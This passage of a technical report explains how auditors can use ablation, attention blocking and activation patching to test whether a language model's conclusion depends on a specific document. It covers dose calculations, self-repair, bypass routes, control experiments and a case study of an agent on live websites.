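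Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offer another explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). They argue that the compensating parts constantly oppose the main signal rather than switching on after the damage, so their opposition fades when an edit weakens that signal. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested responded in rough proportion to the main signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. Under either explanation, disabling one component understates what it normally contributes.

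Ahmad and colleagues also show why zero and mean ablation can be hard to compare. Suppose a component's activation is $a$ for a true statement and $a'$ for its false counterpart. Replacing the activation with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a},$$

where 1 is the original signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the opposite signal. If the activation is 4 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -3$. That pushes the model three times as far toward "false" as an actual false statement would. If the component's average over many inputs is 3.5, mean ablation gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and removes only half of the signal. An auditor who can calculate the dose should report it with the result.

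### Bypass routes in a known circuit

A model can also have several working routes to an answer at once. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how models classify a sentence after seeing a few labeled examples. It proposes a circuit, a set of connected parts that together perform a task. In this proposed circuit, the model encodes each text, attaches the encoding to its label, and copies the labels of similar examples to the position where it will answer.

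The study blocked each connection in Llama 3 8B, which had an accuracy of 68.55 percent with four examples:

| Blocked in all layers | Change in accuracy | Same number of random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Example texts to the tokens that encode them | −30.60 points | −1.61 |
| Encodings to labels | −3.42 points | −0.18 |
| Labels to the answer position | −10.22 points | −0.06 |

Blocking random connections had little effect, so the circuit clearly matters. But the last connection doesn't seem to be the only way the examples help. Removing the examples altogether lowered performance by 17.90 points, while blocking that connection preserved more than 40 percent of their benefit.

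The study suggests several bypasses. Different heads may run the same kind of circuit in parallel. The model also processes each example as if it were a question about the earlier ones, and the answer position may copy those intermediate results. Blocking this copying alone lowered performance by 1.56 points. The study doesn't list every bypass, so it is unclear how much of the remaining benefit these explain. Similarly, if an auditor blocks the best-known route from a document, other routes will probably remain.

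### Specific and general damage

To interpret an edit, the auditor needs to know what else it broke:

| | Mainly affects questions about the document | Also damages unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **The inference fails** | The edited part probably carried something the inference needed | The model may have lost an ability it needs for almost any answer |
| **The inference survives** | Another route, another document or memory was probably enough | The inference withstood the damage, but the edit may have missed the document's route |

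The upper right cell produces false positives. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in five models and disabled them. To account for the damage that any removal causes, they also disabled random components of the same number and type, and calculated

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random parts} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

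Most circuits passed this test. The researchers then disabled the circuits of other tasks. With one method of finding circuits, disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did, and with a second method by 5.4 points more. The circuits largely consist of feed-forward parts that many tasks share, so random components are not a sufficient control. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example to the next.

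Shih and colleagues had a similar problem. When they also exchanged values along a second direction, the effect on new color questions roughly doubled. But directions learned from shuffled labels did at least as well in all 99 trials, so the increase doesn't show that authority occupies more than one dimension.

False negatives come from self-repair, bypass routes and redundant sources, or from an edit that didn't work. In *From Parameters to Answers*, some edits failed because they were so small that they rounded to zero in the 16-bit format that models commonly use, a problem an auditor could easily miss. The researchers switched to 32-bit numbers, checked what the software had written, and compared each edit with eight random changes of equal size.

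Three controls address most of these problems:

- **Random parts of equal size.** The auditor disables other heads in the same layers, or blocks attention to another passage. The conclusion should usually survive.
- **Unrelated tasks.** The edited model answers questions that don't involve the document. Its accuracy should stay about the same.
- **Restoration.** The auditor keeps the edit but puts back the original values at a later point. If the conclusion returns, the edit acted through that point.

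It also helps to check that a block completely cuts off the document. In a separate run, the auditor can add an invented reference number to the document and ask the model for it with the block in place. If the model can still report the number, information from the document is getting past the block. In that case, the model reaching the same conclusion with the block in place is little evidence of whether it needed the document.

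### Applying the methods to an agent's error

Most of these experiments use short prompts that researchers wrote for them. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried similar methods on an agent using live websites. The software gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of possible actions for each page, but 32.6 percent of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, it tried to type in a search box that the page didn't have.

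The best combination of amplified attention heads and weakened feed-forward parts corrected 8.9 percent of the errors and spoiled 2.4 percent of the valid actions. Pushing the activations along a learned direction corrected 85 percent of the errors and spoiled 7 percent of the valid actions, but it lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Preventing an error this way may not show what caused it.

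The case study also found redundancy between sources. Adding noise to the activations for the list of actions changed the agent's decision only when the list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its own history. An auditor would therefore have to block both the list and the history.

Comparing two runs was also difficult. Removing the correct action from the list led the model to invent one only 38 percent of the time, and the two runs then went on to different pages. Activation patching needs inputs that match almost token for token, so an auditor should apply it to one logged model call at a time, not to an entire replay.

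### Scale and access

Most of these findings come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the best-understood example of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used attention blocking on a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, but only to study multiplication. Researchers have not yet shown that interventions inside a model of that size can reliably trace a conclusion from a long research run to one document.

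Verification is difficult even with full access to the model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, in December 2026, that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Without such an account, an auditor can still test whether blocking one document changes one conclusion, but if the conclusion survives, it is hard to know whether the model reached it by a route that nobody thought to block.

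An outside auditor of a closed model can ask the provider to run the blocks on the exact logged input, since results from an open model may not apply to it. The auditor should choose the controls in advance and ask for every result, including those from blocks that changed nothing.
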